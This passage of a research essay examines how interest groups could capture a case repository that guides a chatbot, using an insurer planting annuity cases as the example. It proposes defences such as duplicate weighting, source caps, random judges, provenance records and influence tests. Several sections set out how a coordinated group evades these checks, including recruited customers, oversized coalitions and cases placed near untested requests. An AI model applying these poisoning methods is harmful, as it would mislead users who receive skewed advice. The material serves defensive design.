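The best reply to the objection is to give vetters few grounds for rejection. Under the procedures described here, they can reject a case for an unconfirmed sender, unanswered questions or a false claim, but not because its facts or likely verdict are unwelcome. Otherwise they can only relabel a case or add to it. A second vetter can recheck a random sample of decisions without knowing what the first decided. These measures answer much of the objection, though vetters still choose which facts to pursue and can often guess which side a case favors.

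Vetting cannot adequately guard against a true case that someone chose for its effect. Asking the insurer how many customers it chose from helps only if it answers honestly. If it does, the operator can ask to pick the cases itself. But the insurer could quietly encourage five satisfied customers to write in on their own, and each could then pass every check on identity, truth and interest. A consumer group might supply the missing facts, but only if it knows them, and the insurer may have paid its angriest customers to stay silent. Nothing in any of the five submissions would justify rejecting it, so the operator also has to limit how much a cluster of similar cases can affect the AI's answers.

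## Balanced sampling and limits on any group's weight

The insurance company's five annuity cases may all pass careful vetting and enter the repository, but the operator can still limit their combined effect. It can count similar cases as one, cap what any source contributes, choose judges and cases at random, or accept only verdicts that opposing groups both support. No known study has tested these limits on a case repository, so the evidence comes from research on preference training, citizens' assemblies and social media.

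### Counting near-duplicates once

In the original example, the company's five planted cases beat four older ones by 5 votes to 4. Suppose the five tell one customer's story in different words. If the operator gives each of these near-duplicates one-fifth of a vote, together they count as one case, and the company loses by 4 votes to 1.

The operator has to merge the copies before it fills the retrieval window. Otherwise nine copies could take all nine places, and the company would win by 1 to 0 even though each copy had only one-ninth of a vote. If the operator merges them first, they take up one place, the eight closest older cases take the rest, and the company loses by 8 to 1.

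Merging can also remove legitimate cases. The four older cases might be GPT-4's variations on a single seed case, worded similarly enough to count as copies. Merging them would make the vote 1 to 1, and the closest case, which is the company's, would break the tie. An operator should therefore not merge cases that differ in a fact the experts considered important.

It is also hard to say how similar two cases must be to count as copies, since a language model can produce anything from a light paraphrase to a loosely related story. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid choosing a single cutoff by averaging the weights calculated at many distances. At each distance, their method links every pair of items closer than that distance, then groups the items that have exactly the same links. Each group gets an equal share of the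 total weight, which its members split.

A correction for similarity between items caps a campaign's total weight, however many copies it submits. A group can raise that cap only by writing items that differ more from one another. In a small simulation, an attacker added 20 variations of one post to a feed of 26 posts. The campaign made up almost half the feed without the correction, but had only about as much weight as a few independent posts with it.

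The feed also contained six similar posts from unconnected users, and these lost weight too, because the method can't distinguish six customers who had the same experience from one customer using six names. Berriaud and colleagues leave the measure of distance to the designer, and recommend choosing it openly and by agreement because it determines what counts as a copy.

### Copies in preference training

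Copies can have a less obvious effect when a developer trains a model on people's judgments. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the standard RLHF method, whose algorithm turns people's paired comparisons into a score, r(x), for each answer x. The algorithm assumes that a person prefers x to y with probability

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. The algorithm then looks for the scores that minimize

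−Σ p(x beats y) × log[e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))] + (λ/2) × Σ r(x)²

Here p(x beats y) is the share of comparisons with y that x won. The first sum covers every pair of answers and measures how badly the scores predict people's choices. The second sum keeps the scores from becoming too large, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

The resulting scores rank answers by their average share of wins against everything in the dataset, which is close to the Borda count described earlier. Adding a copy of one answer gives every other answer an extra opponent of the same kind, so the averages can change even though nobody has changed their mind.

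Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example that also works for the annuity. Suppose the chatbot could compare products, recommend the annuity or refuse to discuss it. Forty percent of judges rank these answers in that order. Another 30 percent rank refusing first, then comparing, then recommending, and the last 30 percent rank recommending first, then refusing, then comparing. The table shows how often each answer wins, in percent, counting an answer's comparison with itself as 50.

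| Answer | Against comparing | Against recommending | Against refusing | Average | Average with a second refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare products | 50 | 64 | 45 | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| Recommend the annuity | 36 | 50 | 64 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Refuse | 55 | 36 | 50 | 47.0 | 47.8 |

At first, the answer that compares products has the highest average. If someone adds a reworded copy of the refusal, the answer that recommends the annuity moves into first place, because it does well against refusals and is now compared with two of them. An insurer that wants the annuity recommended would therefore gain by copying the refusal. Copying the recommendation would backfire, because it would raise the average for the product comparison to about 56 percent. An operator who looked only for copies of the recommendation would miss the copied refusal.

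The remedy is to weight each answer by how unusual it is. Procaccia and colleagues treat all possible answers as points in a space, and an answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. In their example, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is added very close to the third, the first two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the near-duplicates share the remaining 0.42.

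The algorithm minimizes the same expression as before, but multiplies each pair's term by w(x) × w(y) and each r(x)² by w(x). In the annuity example, suppose each of the three answers originally has a weight of one-third. The two refusals then have one-sixth each, the averages return to 53, 50 and 47, and comparing products wins again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a copy's effect on the scores becomes as small as one likes if the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the comparisons accurately reflect the population's preferences.

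The researchers also tried the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and played three types of judge with different tastes. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons from these topics, and another added "restaurants", which nearly duplicates food. With the standard method, this addition changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. As in the annuity example, the topic that gained was not the one that had been duplicated. With the weighted method, the scores were about the same in both datasets.

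The experiment involved one question and no human judges, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The weights also depend on which answers count as possible, although the result held for both definitions they tried. A group might also exploit the weights by submitting a few deliberately odd answers. An answer with no close neighbors represents a large part of the space of possible answers, so these few could receive more weight than many ordinary ones.

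### Capping each source

The company can avoid the rule on near-duplicates by submitting cases about five customers with different jobs, incomes and families. All five cases still have to resemble the 62-year-old's request, but they can differ enough from one another to get a full vote each. The company then wins by 5 votes to 4, as it did at the start.

A source cap would stop this by giving all cases from one source at most one vote in any retrieval window. The company's five cases would then count as one, and it would lose by 4 to 1. But if the company persuades five real customers to submit the cases under their own names, the customers will pass any identity check as five sources, and the company will win again.

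| The company's five cases | Limit | For recommending | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | None | 5 | 4 |
| Near-duplicates | Copies share one vote | 1 | 4 |
| Dissimilar, one source | Copies share one vote | 5 | 4 |
| Dissimilar, one source | Each source has one vote | 1 | 4 |
| Dissimilar, five identities | Both limits | 5 | 4 |

The cap has to apply to each window, since a cap on the whole repository would be too loose. With a 1 percent cap per source on a repository of 10,000 cases, the company could still submit 100, enough to reverse the answers to 20 kinds of request at five cases each.

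Caps can also hurt groups that speak for many people. A legal aid clinic might submit cases for 40 tenants who would never write in, while 40 landlords submit their own. Under a strict cap, the clinic would have one vote in a window and the landlords could fill the rest. The operator could treat each tenant as a separate source if the clinic vouches for them, but then it would have to let the insurer vouch for its customers. One compromise is to make exceptions only for organizations with no financial interest in the verdict, though somebody would have to decide which ones qualify.

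### Choosing judges by lot

Neither weighting cases nor taking the median rating helps if an interest group packs the panel of judges, but selecting judges at random makes packing harder. Suppose the operator draws five judges for each case from a pool of 1,000 people, and the insurer has recruited 50 of them. The chance that at least three of the five are the insurer's recruits is about one in 900. If people could choose which cases to judge, the insurer would only have to send three. Random selection protects less well against a large group. If the insurer had recruited 300 of the 1,000, it would control about one panel in six.

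The pool usually consists of volunteers, who are seldom typical of the population. Organizers of citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly chosen residents to advise on policy, deal with this by setting quotas. They invite a random sample of the population, ask those who accept about characteristics such as age, education and opinions, and use an algorithm to draw a panel that meets the quotas.

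The quotas give volunteers a reason to lie. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-seat assembly on climate policy, based on a real one. The organizers reserve two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, because they make up 20 percent of the population. But only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned, and the other 96 compete for eight seats. A volunteer among the 96 has about an 8 percent chance of selection if she tells the truth. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 percent. She may also take a seat meant for someone who really is less concerned.

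No algorithm can remove this incentive completely. If a group volunteers less often than others, filling its seats means giving each of its volunteers a better chance of selection. But some algorithms make the problem much worse. Leximin, a widely used one, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It does little to limit the highest chances, so a volunteer who claims a rare combination of characteristics can sometimes be certain of a seat. In tests on eight real datasets, Leximin remained highly manipulable even with a larger pool.

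An algorithm that instead keeps the highest chance as low as possible resists lying much better, especially with a large pool. However, it typically leaves many volunteers with no chance at all, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

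The Goldilocks expression grows if anyone's chance of selection is far above or below the average. On seven of nine real datasets, Goldilocks came within 10 percent of the best attainable result for both the highest and the lowest chance. In four of the nine, the quotas were so tight that any algorithm had to guarantee somebody a seat.

People who run assemblies told Baharav and Flanigan that some volunteers seem to misstate who they are. These volunteers usually claim to belong to a marginalized group that few volunteers come from, particularly if the claim is hard to check. Most seem to act alone, though this could change if assemblies gained more political power. These reports are anecdotal and don't show how often volunteers misstate who they are. An insurer recruiting judges for a repository would have more reason to coordinate its volunteers.

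A repository's operator could reduce the incentive by recruiting a larger pool and setting fewer quotas. Flanigan and colleagues suggest dropping characteristics that strongly affect who volunteers. But these may matter most, such as whether a judge has ever lost money on an annuity.

Volunteers also need to know that the operator didn't choose the panel. Some assembly organizers publish a numbered list of possible panels, usually 1,000, with the members' names removed. Volunteers can work out their chance of selection by counting the panels that include them. The organizers then draw one number in public.

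### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

An operator can also decline to accept a verdict until people who usually disagree both support it. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social media platform X, works like this. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at the center of the system:

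predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings. Each person's viewpoint is a single number that usually reflects their political leaning. X generally displays a note only if the note's score exceeds 0.40.

The last term in the formula accounts for one-sided support. Suppose 100 people with a viewpoint of 0.5 rate a note as helpful, and 10 people with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate it as not helpful. The average rating is 0.91. Roughly, the algorithm draws a straight line through the ratings and takes its height at a viewpoint of 0, which is 0.5. Another 1,000 supporters with a viewpoint of 0.5 would raise the average to 0.99 but would not move the line. This simplified version ignores the adjustments for generosity and the overall average, and a penalty that keeps the estimates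 small.

A group can't win this way by numbers alone, but its members can coordinate to look like political opponents before they support the same note, because the algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with real data from X and found that, among notes with below-median scores, as many as 10.7 percent could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.

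That figure covers only the core formula. X has other defenses, including checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. In response to this research, X also added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings from people it had asked to rate notes. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. This resembles choosing judges by lot. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in showing that it can be fixed.

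Groups can also use the system to block notes. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters voted against helpful notes with one leaning. When they made up about 20 percent of all raters, they blocked every such note without affecting the others. The sudden lack of notes from one side would at least be visible.

Requiring broad agreement also leaves many disputes unresolved. Of the 1.85 million notes that Selvam and colleagues examined, 7.9 percent had the status "helpful" and 88.1 percent needed more ratings. If a repository had a similar rule, many disputed cases might never receive a verdict. The chatbot would then rely on older cases or a general policy, so a group that liked the resulting answers would only have to prevent agreement to keep them.

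An interest group may also include people on both sides of the division that the algorithm measures. People who sell annuities vote for different parties. If they all supported a recommendation, a system that measured only political viewpoints could wrongly count them as a broad coalition. For annuity cases, the operator would want agreement between sellers and customers. Adding more dimensions might capture that division, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might also start to measure differences in writing style or humor.

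### Who chooses the cases

All these limits apply after somebody has decided which cases the judges will consider. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, shows how much power that choice can involve. Before the Board began work, one of its leaders told Fortune (2020) that it expected hundreds of millions of requests for review and would have to "select just a few". By the time it announced its first cases, it had received more than 20,000 and chosen six, five from users and one from Facebook.

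Members of the Oversight Board take turns on a committee that chooses cases by majority vote. Each turn lasts three months, according to Lawfare, and this rotation limits how long any member can influence the choice. The committee looks for cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Under its selection criteria, the Board also seeks cases from a range of regions and languages and considers its strategic priorities (Oversight Board, 2024).

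These criteria are reasonable, but they leave much to the committee's judgment. Two committees could follow them and still choose entirely different cases from the same 20,000. Meta also has some influence, because the Board can refuse the company's ordinary referrals but must decide urgent ones within 30 days. None of this shows that anyone has misused the process, and a committee may be better than a lottery at finding a case that affects millions of people.

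A repository could combine the two by letting a committee set the categories and then drawing cases by lot within each one. Suppose the operator has room for 20 annuity cases and receives 600. Of these, 560 concern customers who never paid the withdrawal charge, and 40 concern customers who did. The insurer submitted 540 of the 560. A simple lottery would select only one or two cases about customers who paid. If records show that 30 percent of all customers pay the charge, the operator can instead draw six cases about customers who paid and 14 about customers who didn't.

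This ensures that the missing experience appears in the repository. But the insurer would still supply 13 or 14 of the 14 favorable cases, so the operator would also need a source cap. And if nobody had submitted a case about the charge, the operator would have to seek some out.

### Who sets the categories and shares

The 14-to-6 split depends on separating customers by whether they paid the charge. If the operator had balanced the cases by age, sex and region, the repository could look representative and still leave out nearly everyone who lost money. An interest group could therefore gain more by influencing the list of categories than by submitting cases.

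Research on citizens' assemblies suggests that balanced sampling needs to cover more than demographics. In a survey reported in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical members would represent them better. Political alignment and views on the issue mattered substantially more to them than demographic characteristics. The study also found that when organizers leave out a characteristic, quotas for related ones can't always make up for it.

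Categories also create incentives for people who submit cases. If a repository has 20 places for rural customers and receives only 25 such cases, the insurer can improve its cases' chances of selection by describing its customers as rural. The climate assembly's reserved seats have the same problem. Checking whether cases belong in their category matters most where there are few submissions.

Even with the right categories, the earlier dispute over the mix of cases remains. Choosing cases in proportion to how often each outcome occurs can produce bad answers when the chatbot follows the majority. If 30 percent of customers pay the charge, a typical window of nine cases would hold about three customers who paid it and six who didn't. The chatbot would then recommend the annuity to everyone whose request gave no sign of when they would need their money, including the 30 percent who would go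 on to pay the charge.

Equal shares would also mislead, because half the cases would then involve a charge that fewer than a third of customers pay. The vote would also usually be close enough for one or two cases to decide it. With either set of shares, the chatbot would not ask the 62-year-old when she will need her savings unless the judges could choose a verdict of "more information needed".

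Giving opposing positions equal representation among the judges causes a different distortion. Suppose 90 percent of the public wants the chatbot to explain the charge and 10 percent thinks it should simply recommend the annuity. A panel with equal numbers from each side would make public opinion look evenly divided and give each person in the minority nine times as much influence as each person in the majority. A minority sometimes deserves that protection, but the same rule would benefit annuity sellers, who could also be a minority.

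Even a perfectly representative panel can be wrong about the facts. If most people believe that hardly anyone pays the charge, a random sample of judges will probably believe it too. The operator should take the 30 percent figure from company or regulatory records and give it to the judges, who can then decide what the chatbot should tell customers. Facts and judgments are not always easy to separate, however. Whether a charge is "rare" at 30 percent is partly a matter of judgment, and the insurer and the consumer group would each want to choose the wording.

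## Recording provenance and testing for influence

The operator of a repository needs to record each case's provenance, meaning who supplied, funded, edited and judged it. A cap on each source works only if this record shows which cases share a source. The operator also needs the record to undo a campaign, because a group's submissions may already have been used to generate variations and train models by the time anyone notices.

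### A record for each case

The operator can open a record when a case arrives and add to it at every later step. The table shows a completed record for an invented case, in which the insurance company openly submits a satisfied customer's story.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Case | Number 2107. A 64-year-old retired bus driver asks whether to put $50,000 into an annuity |
| Submitter | The insurance company, with the customer's permission. Staff confirmed the facts with him by phone |
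| Funder | The company, which paid a freelance writer $300 |
| Declared interest | The company sells the annuity. It picked this customer from 1,000 |
| Original text | Arrived March 3. Staff keep an unaltered copy |
| Edits | March 26: after a question from a consumer group, staff added that he did not expect to need the money for ten years |
| Generated from | Nothing, since this is a seed case. Three later variations change when he needs the money |
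| Judges | Five people, drawn by lot from a pool of 1,000. One sold annuities, so the operator drew a replacement |
| Votes | Three for "recommend", two for "compare products". No earlier panel judged the case |
| Rejected submissions | Two others from the company. Nobody confirmed the first, and the second presented an invented customer as real |

Someone who saw only the verdict would learn that the chatbot should recommend the annuity. Someone who read the full record would also learn that one more vote on the other side would have reversed the verdict, and that the judges knew the customer could wait ten years for his money. They would also see that the company had tried to pass off an invented customer as real, which is a reason to examine its other cases more closely.

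Recording earlier panels guards against an operator who keeps convening judges until a panel gives the preferred verdict. If rejected submissions are also recorded, outsiders could question uneven vetting, for example if vetters rejected 40 percent of consumer groups' cases and 5 percent of insurers' cases.

An operator could hide its own interference by rewriting the record. Staff should therefore correct an entry by adding a new one and keeping the old one, and an outside auditor should receive a dated copy of the record every day. Neither precaution exposes a company that gets a customer to submit a case on its behalf, since the record would then show no funder.

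### What courts ask of outsiders

American federal appeals courts already require a short record of this kind with an amicus brief. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae* (2026) gives the current text. The filer, called the amicus, must identify itself and explain its interest in the case. Unless it is a government, it must also disclose:

- whether a lawyer for one of the parties wrote any of the brief
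- whether a party or its lawyer gave money to pay for the brief
- whether anyone else gave money to pay for it, and who they are

The last question exempts the amicus's own members and lawyers, which leaves a gap. If the annuity company wanted to influence a lawsuit between a rival insurer and a customer, it could join a retirees' association, pay for the association's brief the same day and stay anonymous.

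The committee that drafts these rules spent several years on gaps like this. One proposal would have required an amicus to disclose whether a party had given it an amount equal to 25 percent or more of its annual revenue. Eid (2025), the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* that supporters thought a group that dependent on a party would probably favor it. Some members of the public wanted a threshold of 10 percent. Opponents objected to the work of compliance and doubted that there was much of a problem to solve. The committee dropped the proposal by 5 votes to 4. The minority was not persuaded by objections from the people who would have had to make the disclosures.

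A narrower proposal would have closed the gap for new members by requiring an amicus to name anyone who gave more than $100 toward a brief, unless that person had first joined the organization at least a year earlier. The committee approved it unanimously, and it was due to take effect on December 1, 2026.

In March 2026, Dever and Eid asked the Supreme Court to return the whole package of proposed changes to the rules on amicus briefs (*Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32*, 2026). Senior members of the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, feared that an organization's new members would stop contributing if they had to disclose their membership publicly. The Court did not send the package to Congress, so the current rule remains in force.

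In April the committee voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, to drop the requirement for new members. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) sets out what remains. An amicus less than a year old would have to give its creation date, which might expose a group set up for one lawsuit. An amicus would also have to disclose whether a party owned or controlled most of it. If a party knew that an amicus had failed to disclose the party's role, the party would have to disclose it. An amicus would no longer have to name outsiders who gave $100 or less.

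The next committee up approved this version in June 2026 for submission to the Judicial Conference, according to the U.S. Courts status log *Sen. Whitehouse and Rep. Johnson (23-AP-K)*. The Supreme Court would still have to adopt it and send it to Congress. On the usual timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

### The case against naming members

The main objection to disclosure is that people who fear retaliation might leave an organization or never join. For this reason, the Supreme Court refused in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) to let Alabama force the NAACP to reveal its members' names. The Court applied similar reasoning in 2021, when it struck down a California requirement that charities report their major donors to the state.

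Opponents of the amicus proposals relied on these precedents. NTUF, a taxpayers' group, argues in *U.S. Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* (2026) that a disclosure requirement has to survive "exacting scrutiny", which means the government must show that the requirement is closely related to an important public interest and narrowly tailored to it. NTUF thinks the proposals failed this test and would have discouraged people from filing briefs. Some critics may have overestimated the change, however. Eid's 2025 report points out that many of them seemed unaware that the existing rule already required an amicus to name nonmembers who paid for a brief.

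The First Amendment limits what governments can do, so the constitutional argument would not apply to a private company that ran its own repository. The practical worry remains, because a tenant may decide not to describe her eviction if her landlord could find her name, and a patients' group may lose members who want to keep their illness private.

The committee's explanation of its revised rule offers a way to limit the damage. The rule requires more disclosure about money from parties than about money from anyone else, partly because an amicus can easily check its accounts for a few names. It also distinguishes payments for a particular brief from general donations, which people make for many reasons. A repository could likewise ask every submitter about money from companies whose products the case concerns, and about other donors only if they paid for that submission.

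The committee kept the exemption for members partly to protect small groups. A large organization can pay for a brief from its general budget and has no contributors to name, while a small one has to raise the money from contributors. If a repository's operator asked only who had paid for each case, large organizations would have the same advantage. The insurer's salaried staff could write its submissions at no separate cost, so the operator should count staff time as funding.

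A judge can recognize a bad argument in an amicus brief by reading it, so some people argue that a court needs no information about the amicus. This reasoning is weaker for a repository, because nobody can tell from a true story about one contented customer that its source passed over 300 discontented ones.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how public input affects its models. In August 2025 it reported on its collective alignment work, in which more than 1,000 people ranked possible answers to prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised parts where they didn't. It also released the data.

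The data cover several entries in the provenance record. Outsiders can examine how people split over a prompt and recalculate the result without some of the participants. But OpenAI supplied the prompts, so it had considerable control over which questions people considered, and an interest group would have had little chance to submit its own cases. OpenAI also decided which disagreements would change the document.

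By contrast, when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it gave only a general description of the role of the outside experts it had consulted. Readers can study the finished text, but they can't trace a sentence to the person who suggested it or find out which suggestions Anthropic turned down.

Neither approach lets an outsider measure how much any participant changed a model's answers. OpenAI's data come closer because they include individual judgments, but a revision to the Model Spec affects users only through later training that outsiders can't repeat.

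### Removing a source to measure its influence

An operator that looks up its cases can measure influence directly. It keeps a fixed set of test requests, removes every case from one source, runs the requests again and counts the verdicts that change:

influence of source S = number of requests whose verdict differs between the full repository and the repository without S

The test must refill each retrieval window from the remaining cases, as if the source had never contributed. The following figures are invented because no known study has applied this test to a case repository.

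Suppose the repository holds 10,000 cases and the annuity company supplied 50 of them. It placed five cases near each of ten common kinds of request, enough to win every vote by 5 to 4. The operator's 1,000 test requests include six of each kind, or 60 in total. When the operator removes the company's cases, older cases take their place in the votes and all 60 verdicts change, which shows that 0.5 percent of the cases decided 6 percent of the test verdicts.

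The operator then needs a baseline for the number. If a language model sorts the retrieved cases, a few verdicts may change from run to run even when the repository stays the same. Cases on one topic are also more likely to affect the same requests than cases scattered across the collection.

| What the operator removes | Changed verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat run) | 4 |
| 50 cases at random | 7 |
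| 50 annuity cases from other sources | 15 |
| The company's 50 cases | 60 |

The company's cases have four times the effect of similar cases from other people, which is a good reason to investigate. If the other annuity cases had changed 55 verdicts, the 60 changed by the company's cases would give little reason to investigate.

The result also depends on the test requests. If the operator had included 60 requests of each kind, the same 50 cases would have changed 600 verdicts. The operator should choose the requests before it suspects anyone, preferably by sampling real traffic, and add rare situations in which a bad answer could do serious harm.

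### Why a large effect isn't proof

A source can also have a large effect because it filled a gap. The patients' group from the earlier example would do badly on this test, but removing its forty cases would make nearly every answer about the rare disease worse.

Close questions can produce the same result, because a single case may decide them even if its source planned nothing.

To find out whether the company made the answers worse, the operator can give the 60 requests to new, randomly chosen judges, who see both answers to each request without knowing which one depends on the company's cases. If the judges prefer the answer without those cases for 52 of the 60 requests, the company has probably moved the repository away from the repository's standard. If they prefer the answer with those cases for most requests, the cases may have helped.

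Capture also requires deliberate effort, which neither the count nor the new judges can establish. The provenance records may help, for instance by showing that all 50 customers came from the 700 who never paid the withdrawal charge. An investigator would still want to ask the company how it chose them, since they might have come from a list of happy customers that its marketing department keeps for other purposes.

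### What the test misses

Removing cases can't reveal the effect of cases that nobody submitted. The 300 customers who paid the charge submitted no cases, and their absence may matter more than anything the company sent in. The operator can partly make up for this, but only if someone suspects what is missing. It can then write a few cases about the missing experience, have judges decide them, add them to a copy of the repository and count the changes.

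Hidden coordination is harder to detect. Suppose the company persuades five customers to submit one case each, and those cases win the vote in a window by 5 to 4. If the operator removes any one of the five cases, an older case enters and reverses the vote, so the test would flag all five customers. If the company recruits a sixth customer, the vote becomes 6 to 3, and removing any one customer's case still leaves it at 5 to 4. The test would then flag none of the six customers, although together they decide the answer.

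The operator would have to remove all six sources at once, but it doesn't know which six. A repository with 1,000 sources has more than a quadrillion possible sets of six. The operator therefore has to look for leads in the provenance records, such as a shared writer, submissions in the same week or similar phrasing, and remove each suspicious set together. A careful interest group would leave few such leads.

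The same method can measure the influence of people who never submitted a case. The operator can recalculate verdicts without a particular judge's votes, or remove every variation that one expert suggested. If the consultant in the earlier example had persuaded a workshop to vary customers' fear of the stock market, removing those variations would show how many answers depended on her idea.

A model that learned from the cases in training is much more expensive to test. The developer has to train a second model without the source's cases and compare the two. Since two models can differ even after training on identical data, the developer may need to train several of each. This is probably affordable only for small models or for the sources that worry the developer most.

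### Repairing the repository

If the operator suspects capture, it should first suspend the source's cases, so that the chatbot stops retrieving them but the operator keeps them and their records. Suspension is easy to reverse, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than deletion. But suspension also gives rivals a reason to make false accusations. A consumer group's cases could disappear for months because an insurer complained. A deadline of perhaps 30 days would limit this by requiring the operator to restore the cases or publicly extend the suspension.

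The operator then traces which other cases were derived from those. Suppose ten of the company's 50 cases served as seeds, and a language model wrote 15 variations of each. Those 150 variations bring the total to 200 cases, or 2 percent of the repository. The source-removal test would have underestimated the company's influence if it removed only the original 50.

The variations don't all deserve the same treatment as their seeds. Some may describe customers who need their money early, which the company left out. Deleting every variation would throw away useful cases and the work of honest judges. The operator can suspend those that repeat the seed's slant and leave the others in place until someone reviews them.

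Next, new judges decide the suspended cases without knowing the old verdicts or the accusation. They should also see contrasting cases, because a panel that saw only cases about satisfied customers would probably reach the same verdicts as the first. With 200 cases and a limited budget, the operator can begin with those that determined the most answers. The new judges will confirm some of the old verdicts, and the operator should restore those even if the company had bad motives for submitting the cases.

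Finally, the operator reruns the fixed set of requests to see whether the repair caused new problems. Removing 50 cases might leave so few precedents on some question that the chatbot relies on a poor match.

People who received bad advice may need help too. If the operator logs which cases determined each answer, it can tell the 62-year-old that the recommendation was unreliable. Prompt notice matters because annuity buyers can often cancel without a charge only for a short time after signing. The log is sensitive because it links people to questions about their money and health.

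A model that has already learned from the cases needs a separate correction. The safest is to return to a version of the model from before the cases entered its training data and retrain it on the repaired collection. The developer can do this only if it recorded which version of the repository each model used. Training the existing model further on corrected verdicts takes less compute, but it might work less well on a verdict about annuities than it did on the planted responses that Souly and colleagues studied.

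Further training can also overcorrect. A model trained on hundreds of corrected cases in which it should not recommend an annuity may become reluctant to discuss pensions or savings accounts. The developer should therefore test the model with reworded annuity questions, to see whether it still gives the old answer, and with questions on related subjects, to see whether the correction has affected those answers too. Until the new model is ready, the developer can add a written instruction about annuities to every relevant request.

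### How much of the record to publish

A complete public record would make capture easier to detect, but it would expose submitters, sometimes even with their names removed. The bus driver's neighbors might recognize him from his age, 64, his old job, and the $50,000 he has to invest, and the original text probably contains more about him than the edited version. The public record could describe him as a retired man in his sixties, while the auditor keeps access to the full text.

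Companies have a weaker claim to privacy than tenants or patients do, so the public record should name any organization that submitted or paid for a case and state its interest in the verdict. Individuals can remain anonymous unless they acted for an organization. Submitters should be able to have their stories deleted later, and the chatbot should then stop using those cases, because nobody could check them any longer.

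The record would also help manipulators. An interest group could use a list of verdicts that passed by 3 votes to 2 to find where a small effort might succeed. If the group also knew the test requests, it could place its cases near questions that the operator never tests and appear to have no influence.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, particularly if the operator itself is steering the repository. An operator could hide the vote splits, claim that publishing them would help manipulators, and quietly reverse every close verdict it disliked. The operator should therefore publish the splits, perhaps after a few months, and accept that some groups will use them. The case for keeping test requests secret is stronger, because the test loses much of its value once people can prepare for it. The operator could publish 200 of the 1,000 as examples, replace some of the others every few months, and give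 the whole set to an auditor to run independently.
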